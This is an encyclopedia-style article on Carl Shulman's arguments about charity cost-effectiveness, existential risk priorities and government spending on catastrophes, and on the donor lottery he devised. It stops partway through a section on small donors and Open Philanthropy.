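# Carl Shulman on Charity Cost-Effectiveness, Existential Risk and Donor Lotteries

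## Carl Shulman and the comparison of charities by expected value

Carl Shulman (born around 1982) is a Canadian-American researcher who writes about how to compare charities, risks to humanity's survival, and artificial intelligence. Many of his readers belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. He also devised the donor lottery, in which donors get a chance, proportional to their donation, to decide where a much larger sum goes.

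Shulman earned a philosophy degree from Harvard, attended law school at New York University, and worked at the law firm Reed Smith and the hedge fund Clarium Capital, according to the EA Wiki, the effective altruism movement's encyclopedia. He then became a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, lists him as its Director of Careers Research in early 2012. By August 2013, when he took part in the recorded phone discussion *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), he was also a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

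Shulman had a financial tie to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker he often wrote about. In a December 2016 essay comparing it with small donors, he disclosed that he did significant consulting for it and said he was writing only for himself. Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, gets its money mainly from the foundation Good Ventures. The EA Wiki still describes Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy and an associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, but the institute closed in 2024, so the entry is not a reliable source for his current position.

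### The basic terms

Cause prioritization means deciding which problems should get the next dollar or hour. A donor with $1,000 is prioritizing causes when choosing between malaria and factory farming, but not when choosing between two charities that distribute bed nets against malaria.

Shulman compares such different things by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A grant with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 99% chance of achieving nothing has an expected value of ten lives. A risk-neutral donor cares only about expected value, and so prefers this grant to one that is certain to save nine lives.

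A donor needs to know the effect of the marginal dollar, the next one given. Suppose a charity treats 100,000 children with its first $1 million but only 50,000 with its second, which it spends in more remote villages. The average cost is about $13 a child, but the marginal cost is $20. Returns to scale describe how the good done per dollar changes with the size of a donation. They diminish if $10,000 does less than ten times the good of $1,000 and increase if it does more, perhaps because only the larger sum will pay for a new employee.

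### Votes and startups

Shulman applied these ideas in *Politics as Charity*, a September 2010 post on the forum LessWrong. He wanted to know whether a campaign contribution could do more good than a donation to a health charity. His opening example is a selfish voter, Jane, who stands to lose $20,000 from a tariff on imported cheese. If she has a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote, her expected gain from voting is two cents, which is hardly enough to justify spending an hour at the polls.

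The expected value of a vote changes when the voter counts its effects on everyone. Shulman quoted the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who guessed that electing one of the candidates in the 2008 US presidential election would leave the world about $10 trillion better off, and that a single vote had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the result. Even after rounding the benefit down to $1 trillion, Schwitzgebel got an expected public benefit of $10,000 per vote. Shulman did not endorse the dollar figure, but he used the same reasoning to suggest that if a vote is worth casting for other people's sake, then other people's votes may be worth paying for.

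To estimate the cost of an extra vote, Shulman relied on randomized experiments, in which campaigns contact some voters and not others and compare turnout. A correlation between spending and winning proves little, because popular candidates also raise more money. The political scientists Donald Green and Alan Gerber, who reviewed dozens of these experiments, estimated that an extra vote costs $29 through door-to-door canvassing and $38 through calls by volunteers. Barack Obama's 2008 campaign spent only $7.39 for each vote he received, but that is an average, and the marginal vote costs more. As a campaign spends more, it has to contact people whose loyalties are harder to guess. If 250 of 1,000 newly mobilized voters back the other side, the net gain is only 500 votes. Shulman settled on a range of $50 to $5,000 per vote.

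For the benchmark he used $3,000, roughly what the charity evaluator GiveWell then thought it cost to save a life through its recommended charities. He put the chance that one vote decides a close presidential election at 1 in 25 million. The rest is arithmetic:

- At $50 a vote, $3,000 buys 60 votes and a 1 in 417,000 chance of deciding the election. The better candidate's victory must then do as much good as saving about 417,000 lives.
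- At $5,000 a vote, $3,000 buys six-tenths of a vote, and the victory must be worth about 42 million lives.

Shulman thought the higher thresholds were more likely. He warned that publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published while dull ones are not, had probably inflated the experimental results, "perhaps drastically". The true cost, he said, could easily exceed $1,000 a vote. At $1,000 a vote, the threshold is 8.3 million lives. A political donation looks hard to justify on those numbers, though Shulman thought carefully casting one's own vote might still be worth the time.

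In the comments, under the question *What is the relationship between purchased votes and policy outcomes?*, one reader objected that the post greatly understated the uncertainty and overstated how far votes shape policy. The criticism is fair, though Shulman had said he would discuss the link between votes and policy in a later post. His hundredfold range covers only the price of a vote. For the value of a victory, which is much harder to estimate, he gives only a threshold for each reader to judge. Another commenter pointed out that donations to one side may provoke donations to the other, which would raise the real price of a vote further.

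Risk neutrality matters more in 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup?* (2012), where Shulman argued that people who give money away have a special reason to take risky jobs. He drew on research by the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward on thousands of American startups that received venture capital. The average founding team made $9.2 million from its shares, but two-thirds made less than $1 million, and the top 2% of firms produced about half of all gains.

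For someone who wants the money for personal spending, such a gamble is worth far less than its average payoff, because a second house adds less to a life than the first. Economists express this with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is zero for a risk-neutral person. At a coefficient of two, doubling a person's wealth cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter. Hall and Woodward calculated that the startup gamble was as good as a sure payment of $9.2 million at a coefficient of zero, $2 million at one, $0.9 million at two and $0.6 million at three.

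Shulman argued that donations behave differently because each additional vaccine goes to another child. A donor can often treat a gift of $1,000 as no better than a 1 in 10 chance of giving $10,000. An engineer choosing between a salaried job and a startup could therefore stop donating from salary and instead pledge, say, half of any startup proceeds above $10 million. The startup might easily fail, and the engineer would then have to spend somewhat less. But Shulman thought that the engineer's personal spending, adjusted for that risk, could equal what the salary would allow, while the donations would do far more good in expectation.

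Shulman stated that the argument holds only while donations stay small relative to the cause. Larger donations would use up its best opportunities, and returns would diminish for charity as they do for houses. In 2015, after the writer Brian Tomasik spotted a missing citation, a note was added to the essay to explain that the $9.2 million was for a whole team. The figure per founder was $5.8 million, including salary. This correction weakens the financial case for any one person, but it leaves the large gap between the raw average and its risk-adjusted value. The sample also includes only firms that had already won venture funding, which many startups never do.

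### GiveWell's 2013 list

In December 2013 Shulman applied the same reasoning to GiveWell. GiveWell (2013) had named three top charities for the season: GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, and two programs that treat children for parasitic worms. It had dropped its previous favorite, the Against Malaria Foundation, because it was slow to arrange bed net distributions and had unspent money.

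Most GiveWell staff thought that cash transfers did a few times less direct good per dollar than deworming, and that the gap with nets was larger still. They favored GiveDirectly partly because its model might catch on and change how aid works. In *Thoughts on GiveWell's 2013 recommendations* (2013), Shulman replied that this hope was a reason to have given earlier. GiveDirectly had expanded its transfers about sixfold since 2012 and received wide press coverage, so each new dollar made a smaller proportional difference to its prospects. If the benefit grew with the logarithm of the charity's budget (a common way to model diminishing returns, in which each doubling of the budget adds the same benefit), a sixfold expansion would cut the value of the next dollar to a sixth of what it had been.

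Shulman concluded that donors committed to following GiveWell could either put their money in an account for later giving and wait for a better recommendation, or pay for the research that would produce one. GiveWell had directed about $9.5 million to charities in 2012, and the amount from small donors was more than doubling. A finding that improves the average impact of $9.5 million by 1% is worth $95,000 of donations, or $190,000 if the money doubles. GiveWell's projected budget for the following year was $1.2 million, and Shulman said he would rather see research spending at 10% of the money moved than at 5%.

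One commenter suggested that falling returns were a sign of success, since the most urgent needs get met first. Shulman answered that this would hold if GiveWell already had a correct and stable ranking, but he expected further research to improve it. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky gave this view some support. He put the chance of finding something twice as good as malaria work within five years at better than even, though he admitted to being "worried about being crazy". He still did not advise small donors to wait, because moving more money helped GiveWell learn and attract attention. By 2016 GiveWell again had the Against Malaria Foundation at the top of its list, so a donor who had waited until then to follow its top recommendation would have given to the same charity as before.

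### Flow-through effects

All these estimates count only direct results, such as a death averted or a household with more cash. They leave out flow-through effects, which are the indirect and later consequences of an act. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Indirect effects* uses the example of bed nets, which directly reduce malaria and may then improve schooling and economic growth. GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* took a broadly hopeful view, arguing that economic development has tended to improve life in many unplanned ways.

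Shulman wanted something easier to measure. In *What proxies to use for flow-through effects?* (2013) he listed candidates, including total economic output, population, the sum of the logarithms of people's incomes, test scores, the number of nuclear-armed states and the price of computing. He warned that although these measures rise and fall together across countries, nobody knows which cause which, and a program that raises one may break its link with the others. For example, a government can raise school attendance without teaching the children much. For some measures, it is also unclear whether a change is good or bad. Technology makes people richer and more capable, but it also hastens dangerous inventions.

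In October 2018 Shulman estimated that saving a drowning child 10,000 years ago would have led to hundreds of additional human lives by today. He restated the reasoning in *Flow-through effects of innovation through the ages* (2018). In a population of *n* people, one more person adds 1/*n* to the labor and ideas available, and so speeds up technological progress by some sizable fraction of 1/*n*. Because *n* was tiny in ancient times, the speedup was large.

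Suppose, for illustration, that 5 million people were alive and the child lived another 30 years. Progress over those 30 years would be faster by one part in 5 million, so every later stage of history would arrive about three minutes earlier. At a modern population of 7.6 billion, three extra minutes add up to about 45,000 years of life, or about 650 lives of 70 years each.

The result depends on assuming that progress scales with the number of people and that an average child contributes an average share. Shulman also estimated that supporting an ancient innovator would have done a thousand times as much for growth as saving a random child. He guessed that an innovator today contributes ten times as much as the average person, and that this ratio was a hundred times higher in ancient times because so few people were trying to innovate. He conceded that hardly anyone in 500 CE could have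 foreseen the scale of later growth, but thought people could have noticed lasting gains, such as the new crops that reached Rome.

### Nets and hens

Moral judgments can change an estimate even more than guesses about history. In December 2016 Shulman quoted Open Philanthropy's comparison of malaria nets with campaigns that press companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. GiveWell estimated that nets saved a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, at one cent each.

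To compare the two, a donor has to decide what a year of a hen's life is worth relative to a year of a human's. If that weight is *w*, the campaigns deliver the equivalent of one human year for $0.01 ÷ *w*.

| Weight of a hen-year (human year = 1) | Cost of the equivalent of one human year through hen campaigns | Better use of money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.01 | Hens, by 10,000 times |
| 1/10 | $0.10 | Hens, by 1,000 times |
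| 1/100 | $1 | Hens, by 100 times |
| 1/10,000 | $100 | Equal |
| 1/1,000,000 | $10,000 | Nets, by 100 times |

The campaigns achieve nothing if the weight is zero. The ranking of the two options reverses at a weight of 1/10,000, and Open Philanthropy thought the true weight was unlikely to be close enough to that for the options to be similarly good. One is therefore probably far better than the other, but the figures don't show which.

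A risk-neutral donor who is unsure how much weight to give hens can average over the possibilities. Someone who gives a 10% chance to a weight of 1/100 and a 90% chance to zero has an expected weight of 1/1,000, and the campaigns still have ten times the expected value of nets. A donor who dislikes a 90% chance of having done nothing will choose nets on the same evidence. Shulman leaned toward taking hens seriously. He noted that the gap in life-years affected per dollar is larger than the gap in size between human and chicken nervous systems, and that expert opinion on average favors the view that chickens are conscious.

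The estimate for charities that help humans is less certain than a figure of $100 suggests. GiveWell acknowledges that its staff's views on population ethics, such as whether death is worse at some ages than at others, can greatly change how life-saving charities compare with others.

This dependence on uncertain inputs is the main weakness of Shulman's method. Errors multiply, so three inputs that are each ten times too favorable will erase a gap of 1,000 to one. In the 2013 phone discussion, Karnofsky said that cost-effectiveness estimates had often changed greatly once GiveWell examined the details. He would not drop a promising cause because a rough calculation about the far future favored another. Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, argued that the seemingly vast gaps between charities shrink when flow-through effects are counted, since most charities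 affect the wider world in many of the same ways.

Shulman answered in his 2018 post on innovation that an expected-value argument can hold despite wide uncertainty if the ratio is still large after a heavy discount. If his thousandfold advantage for ancient innovators were reduced by a factor of a hundred, they would still be ten times ahead. This is a reasonable defense against errors of known size, but it is weaker for the hens, whose moral weight could be zero. In that case he recommended being cautious about one's own intuitions and spending more time on the ethical questions before giving, though that is a lot to ask of someone donating $1,000.

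## The case for giving priority to existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Most global catastrophes would fall short of that. A nuclear war, for example, could kill billions and still leave survivors who rebuild. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), Shulman explained that a donor can measure a recoverable disaster in lives lost, economic damage and their flow-through effects, and so can compare preventing it with buying bed nets. The value of preventing an existential catastrophe, he said, depends much more on how the donor values future generations.

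Shulman has made two separate arguments for giving existential risks priority. One is based on how large the future could be, and the other counts only people alive now.

### The size of the future

Beckstead and Shulman (2013), in *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy*, set out the first argument for an anonymous philanthropist who had asked what they would do without financial constraints. Nick Beckstead was then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their reasoning has five steps:

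1. Humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting a very long time, becoming very numerous or reaching a very high quality of life. Life on Earth alone could continue for up to about a billion years.
2. From an impartial point of view, almost all the good that anyone can do therefore comes through effects on the very long run.
3. Those effects may depend heavily on how well humanity handles the next hundred years or so, and new technology in particular.
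4. Donors, especially rich ones, can make a small but significant difference to how well humanity copes.
5. They can do this by preparing for specific dangers, such as engineered diseases, or by improving general abilities, such as political coordination.

Suppose that 10 trillion people could live in the future. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth 10 million lives in expectation.

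Beckstead and Shulman's practical advice was broader than this arithmetic suggests. They named five causes to investigate first: immigration reform, better forecasting, research integrity, "philanthropic infrastructure" and global catastrophic risk. Only the last aims directly at preventing extinction. They thought it had an unusually clear connection with the long run and estimated that it received about 0.1% of foundation spending, excluding climate change. They also disclosed that Beckstead was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed 80,000 Hours, one of their examples of philanthropic infrastructure.

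Shulman told GiveWell that AI seemed to pose a larger existential risk than nuclear war or the other global catastrophes. He reasoned that survivors of a nuclear winter would have a chance to rebuild as its effects faded, whereas a hostile AI would grow more capable. A commenter replying under the 2013 essay, apparently Shulman, cited a survey of participants at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks. Their median answers gave AI a higher chance of causing extinction this century than nuclear war or engineered pandemics, but gave those two a higher chance of killing at least a billion people. The commenter added that expert opinion on such questions is "not terribly reliable".

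### Ripple effects and possible people

If the future is large enough to make a tiny change in extinction risk enormously valuable, it also makes other lasting changes enormously valuable, including the flow-through effects of saving a child from malaria. Work aimed at preventing extinction could still be better, but perhaps not by the many orders of magnitude that the population figures suggest. Beckstead had accepted much of this by May 2013, when he argued that people who care about the far future should try to make any lasting improvements they can, and not only minimize existential risk.

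Shulman gave his answer under the essay, in an exchange with Cari Tuna, a co-founder of Good Ventures. He doubted that the programs that do the most for health in the short run would also come close to doing the most for the long run. It would be a surprising coincidence if they did, but this doesn't show how large the difference is. One clear advantage of preventing extinction is that its effect is permanent if it works. A boost to schooling or growth may fade, or may speed up dangerous inventions along with useful ones. One reader argued similarly about immigration reform, saying that the long run depends more on safety than on economic output.

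A different objection comes from person-affecting views, which hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. On these views, extinction would be terrible for the eight billion or so people it killed, but the absence of the trillions who would have been born later would not make it worse, because they would never exist to be harmed.

Some versions of this view count only "necessary people", meaning those who will exist whatever one chooses. In a post from November 30, 2019 (as dated by the *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*), Shulman replied that even on these views, the chance that a great many such people will live in the future may outweigh everything else. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a trillion future people will exist no matter what a donor does. That makes 10 billion necessary people in expectation, more than are alive today, so even a donor who counts only necessary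 people has reason to care mostly about the future.

The reply works better for some long-run projects than for others. It gives the donor a reason to improve the lives of those future people, for instance by preventing a lasting tyranny. But people who will exist only if humanity avoids extinction are not necessary people when the choice is whether to prevent extinction, so such a view leaves out the population that makes the first argument so powerful.

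### Thorstad's objection

Some people hold that the future may be so valuable that making extinction even a little less likely is extremely important. They often also believe that the risk is high. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (summarized in Harris 2023, *Summary*) that the second belief weakens the first, because a civilization that faces high risk in every century probably has a short future to protect.

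In the simplest model, every century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and the risk of extinction is *r* in each century. If humanity gets through this century, its expected value from this century onward is *v*/*r*. A project that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *fr*. The project is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only *v*, the value of a single century.

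High risk can reduce the project's value more in other models. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, the same project is worth *fv*/*r*. That is 1,000*fv* when the risk is 1 in 1,000 per century but only 6*fv* when it is 1 in 6.

Shulman had raised this problem with GiveWell ten years earlier, saying that the value of reducing existential risk depends on how the risk changes over time. He cited the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, which assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year. At that rate, civilization lasts about 1,000 years on average, but Shulman expected it to still exist in a million years. Even a 50% chance of surviving that long requires an average annual risk no higher than about 7 in 10 million, roughly 1/1,400 of the Stern Review's figure.

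He gave several reasons to expect the risk to fall. Technological surprises should become rarer as humanity approaches the limits of what is possible. Violence has declined over history, according to Steven Pinker, and that trend may continue. Settlements spread across space would be harder to destroy all at once, and better surveillance or lie detection could stop people who want to cause a disaster.

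Reducing existential risk this century adds far more to humanity's expected future if the risk later falls. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century and next, then drops to 1 in 10,000 per century. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add about 8,300 years to humanity's expected future. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century forever, the same cut would add six years.

This assumes that risk, which has recently risen and is still rising, will soon drop to almost nothing and stay there. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and thinks it is poorly supported. Few quantities in nature behave like that, so before hearing any specific reasons he would give it less than a one-in-a-million chance. But even at a 1% chance, the one-point cut in the example still adds about 83 years, well above six. The dispute is therefore about how far Shulman's reasons should move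 a very skeptical starting point. AI may be the most important of these reasons, since a system powerful enough to destroy humanity might also be able to protect it if it shared human aims. Thorstad has left that argument for separate treatment, though he agrees that getting it right is very important.

### People alive now

Shulman's second argument avoids these questions. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*, an October 2021 interview, he started from what the US government already pays to save lives. Some agencies will spend up to $4 million to save one American, which makes the death of all Americans a loss of about $1,300 trillion. The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. If that is the chance that all Americans die, a 1% relative reduction in it is worth $1,300 trillion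 × 1/6 × 1/100, or about $2.2 trillion. Shulman thought governments could buy that reduction for far less, with benefits probably more than 1,000 times the cost.

The same reasoning can justify work on very unlikely disasters. Shulman said an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth in "about one in a million centuries". If all American lives are worth $1,300 trillion, removing that risk is worth $1.3 billion a century. The argument helped NASA get money to search for dangerous asteroids. Shulman thought governments neglect other threats partly because voters forget about rare disasters. Spending on flood defenses rises after a flood and then falls again, although the danger has not changed.

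He later worked out the argument more carefully with the philosopher Elliott Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and mainly use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

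Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year program that includes vaccine research, better laboratory safety, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people gives each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. A 0.1-point cut in the risk of catastrophe therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
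2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. Economists convert this into money with the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death. The lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses is about $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
4. Government analysts count future benefits for less than present ones. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, the highest standard discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

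The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans who are already alive. Counting only those people, the benefit would be $517 billion, which would still exceed the cost. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose cautious inputs for this estimate, and they also give others that they find more reasonable.

| Input | Cautious value | Preferred value | Increase in the benefit |
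|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in the decade's risk | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 5 times |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million | 1.7 times |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% | 1.5 times |

The preferred values together raise the benefit to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. That is a strong result for a government program, but far below the 1,000 to 1 cited in the interview. The higher ratio may still be right for the first and best projects, but Shulman and Thornley did not find it for a program of this size.

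### How much the program would reduce the risk

The result depends most on how much the program reduces risk, which is also the input with the least evidence. Economists have studied wages in dangerous jobs for decades, but nobody has measured how much a treaty or a research grant lowers the chance of a global catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure by imagining a huge set of worlds that match everything known about this one. They claim that their program would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 of every 1,000, which they call "a low bar". With the cautious values for the other inputs, the program breaks even at about 1 in 1,600.

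The estimates of total risk are also disputed, but the 17% figure isn't used to calculate the benefits and only helps to make the assumed cut in risk believable. The cautious cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of the decade's estimated risk, and the preferred cut of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter. If the true risk were ten times lower, the program would have to remove more than half of it to achieve the cautious cut.

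The estimates may well be too high. Shulman told GiveWell in 2013 that people who believe the risks are large are more likely to publish estimates of them. The nuclear figure assumes that every full-scale war would kill at least 5 billion people, but Shulman expects fewer deaths from nuclear winter than the researcher whose estimate supports that assumption. The risk may also be lower this decade than in later ones. On the other hand, the 3% for pandemics covers only existential catastrophes, so it leaves out pandemics that kill 5 billion people but allow a recovery.

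The parts of the program also depend to very different degrees on forecasts of unprecedented disaster. Pandemic measures account for about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemize, and they may pass a cost-benefit test without any such forecast. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have struck about once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of another from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost a year.

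AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion over the decade, about 3% of the itemized total, although AI makes up more than half of the estimated risk. Nuclear measures get about the same amount. Together, the two would break even if they prevented one catastrophe in about 32,000 worlds. But their low cost justifies the spending only if the measures reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of their nuclear proposals, and Shulman told GiveWell that some nuclear policies could backfire, whereas bad policy on asteroid searches doesn't increase the danger.

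### What governments and donors can conclude

Shulman and Thornley wanted a second argument partly because the first would require too much sacrifice. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have reason to raise taxes sharply and cut pensions, medical care and parks for the sake of tiny reductions in risk. Voters would not keep such a government in office. Shulman had mentioned a similar worry in 2013, noting that economists such as William Nordhaus reject placing a high value on future generations because doing so would require unacceptable sacrifices from people today.

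Ord disagreed that concern for the future leads to such extremes. He pointed out that many moral views treat the end of humanity as especially bad without requiring unlimited sacrifice. He also said that cost-benefit tests persuade civil servants more than voters. The response was that those moral views give governments little guidance on where to stop spending, while a cost-benefit test sets a definite limit.

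Shulman and Thornley also claim that the cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy built on the first argument, because the cheapest and best projects qualify under both policies and each project leaves less risk for the next one to remove. In their example, a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in an existential catastrophe combine to a 1% risk. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but halving the second after the first removes only a quarter of a point. The example shows why returns would diminish, but its numbers are invented, so it can't establish how steeply, and "almost as much" remains a judgment.

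One exception is refuges, bunkers where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. They would save few people alive today, so they fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley would also count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons, and calculate that $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. They cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, and 50% did so after thinking about the long-term consequences. They argue that longtermists should try to increase this willingness to pay, but should commit to not lobbying for more than it supports.

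A program can pass a government's test and still be a poor choice for a private donor, who can also give to malaria charities. Governments will spend millions of dollars to save one of their citizens, while GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life. If the $400 billion program has a 0.1% chance of preventing at least 5 billion deaths, it saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. With the preferred cut of 0.5 percentage points, the cost falls to $16,000 per life, which is still more than the cost with bed nets.

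For this reason, the forecaster Eli Lifland has argued that prioritizing existential risk over other causes may require caring about future people. One reply was that AI safety would still save present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities, but only for roughly the first $3 billion spent. Some effective altruists have used much lower figures, $125 to $1,250 per life. These apparently come from a proposal about how much funders should be willing to pay for a given cut in risk, so they are not evidence of what the cut would cost. To match bed nets at $5,000 a life, the $10 billion of AI work would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500.

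## The argument for the donor lottery and the conditions it needs

Comparing bed nets with AI safety takes more work than most small donors can justify. If 100 hours of research made a $1,000 donation 30% more effective, the research would be worth $300, or $3 an hour. For a $100,000 donation, the same research would be worth $30,000.

A donor lottery gives small donors a chance at the same advantage. Hoffman's *Claim explainer* (2016) describes ten people who each put in $1,000 and draw one name from a hat. The winner chooses the charity for all $10,000, and the other nine have no more work to do. Nobody keeps any of the money. In a charity raffle, by contrast, the organizer has already picked the charity, and the winner gets a prize such as a car or a holiday.

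People who give to a pooled fund also leave the decision to someone else, but the fund picks its managers for their expertise, not by chance. A donor can also delegate to a trusted friend or to an evaluator such as GiveWell. *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries* notes that this is similar to a lottery because someone with more time does the research. Unlike a donor who delegates, a lottery entrant doesn't have to identify that person in advance. A casino could provide the same long odds, but it keeps part of the bets, and the government taxes the winnings.

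### From Las Vegas to a donor-advised fund

The idea grew out of a problem with lumpy costs. The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, had written about a charity that wanted to hire a program manager. He thought paying a fiftieth of the cost would do less than a fiftieth of the good, because the charity couldn't hire a fiftieth of a person. Shulman answered in *If big donors have much better opportunities than small donors* (January 2014) that such a donor could exchange the donation for a 1 in 50 chance of giving 50 times as much.

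In the rest of his title, Shulman recommended Las Vegas or Wall Street. By Wall Street he meant derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a company's shares. Fees and taxes would take part of the money either way, but he thought donors could keep the loss modest, especially with investments.

He also saw that two donors could trade. Suppose one is giving $500,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, and another has $1,000 but favors a project that needs at least $100,000. The small donor gives the $1,000 to the malaria charity. In return, the large donor agrees to a 1 in 100 chance of moving $100,000 to the small donor's project.

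Finding such a partner is a lot of trouble for $1,000, so in March 2016 Shulman proposed that one charity run a lottery for everybody. The charity would collect donations during the year in a donor-advised fund (DAF), an account holding money that a donor has already given to a charity but can still recommend how to grant. At the end of the year, a public source of random numbers would select a winner, who could take time to research before recommending a grant.

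The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano hosted the first lottery that winter, using his own donor-advised fund. Each man tended to credit the other. Hoffman's explainer says that Shulman implemented the lottery in cooperation with Christiano, wording that Christiano suggested. Shulman gave a more precise account, which Hoffman printed in a footnote. It says that Shulman "came up with the idea and basic method", and that Christiano provided the facility, took in entrants and solved the practical problems.

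Christiano's design differed from the March proposal. He offered a block (the fixed sum that the winner directs) of $100,000, however few people entered. This made him the backstop, the funder who holds the unsold tickets so that a winner can still direct the full block. If he lost, his account might run short of money for causes he cared about, so he planned to take a 1% deduction, known as a haircut, from the payout for a charity of his choice. He was willing to lower the haircut as more people joined, because each ticket he sold reduced his risk.

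Entrants had to trust him because there was no binding contract, and the charity that holds a DAF can legally ignore the account holder's recommendations. Shulman's precedent was Long Bets, a service the Long Now Foundation has run since 2002. Two people bet on a prediction, and the stakes go to the winner's favorite charity, also without a legal guarantee.

### When a ticket beats a donation

Let *V*(*x*) be the good that a donor can do by giving away *x* dollars as well as possible. A ticket that costs *x* and wins with a chance of 1 in *n* pays *n* · *x* · (1 − *h*), where *h* is the haircut. A risk-neutral donor should enter if

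*V*(*n* · *x* · (1 − *h*)) / *n* > *V*(*x*).

If every dollar does the same amount of good, the ticket is slightly worse than the donation because of the haircut. The lottery is better only if a larger sum does enough extra good per dollar to make up for that loss.

In *Donor lotteries*, Shulman (2016) gives the example of Alice, who pays $1,000 for a 1% chance of directing $99,000. Suppose that her $1,000 would do 1,000 units of good if she gave it directly, and that research after a win would make each dollar 30% more effective. The $99,000 would then do 99,000 × 1.3 = 128,700 units, so her 1% chance has an expected value of 1,287 units. Ignoring research costs, she would break even with an improvement of about 1%. If she spent $5,000 of the $99,000 on research, she would need about 6%.

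Winning could help Alice choose better. Charities that can't spare an hour for a $1,000 donor may answer detailed questions from someone with $99,000. She could also invite proposals, hire an auditor or pay for a new position. For amounts below $100,000, Christiano and Shulman both expected most of the gain to come simply from thinking and researching more.

A lottery can be useful even to someone who expects no such gain. Hoffman imagines a donor with $5,000 who would need five hours to find a good charity. If the donor instead enters a lottery with a 10% chance of directing $50,000 and no haircut, they do the research only if they win. The expected donation is still $5,000, but the expected research time falls to half an hour.

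The lottery can be worse than giving directly for a donor attached to one small charity. Shulman's example is a $10,000 donation to an organization with a $50,000 budget, which would probably much prefer the sure $10,000 to a 10% chance of $100,000. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the budget, the sure donation is worth ln(60,000/50,000) ≈ 0.18. The lottery ticket is worth ln(150,000/50,000) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.11, about 40% less, even with no haircut.

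A winner could avoid some of this loss by giving the charity $10,000 and the other $90,000 elsewhere, but only if other charities are about as good. Shulman suggested that supporters of a small charity or cause could hold a lottery among themselves, so that the money stays with someone who values the work. One comment on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* urged donors with an unusual idea that nobody else is likely to fund to support it directly.

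### Competing with a giant foundation

If larger donors do more good per dollar, small donors might give their money to the largest one. Shulman considered this option on December 31, 2016, in *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*, using Open Philanthropy as his main example. He argued that small donors can at least match the value of Open Philanthropy's next dollar through funging, which happens when a large donor gives less to a charity because a small donor gave more. The small donor's money then in effect joins the large donor's budget.

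Suppose Open Philanthropy plans to give a charity $500,000. A small donor gives the charity $1,000 and asks Open Philanthropy to cut its grant to $499,000. The charity still receives $500,000, and Open Philanthropy has $1,000 more to spend on whatever it considers best.

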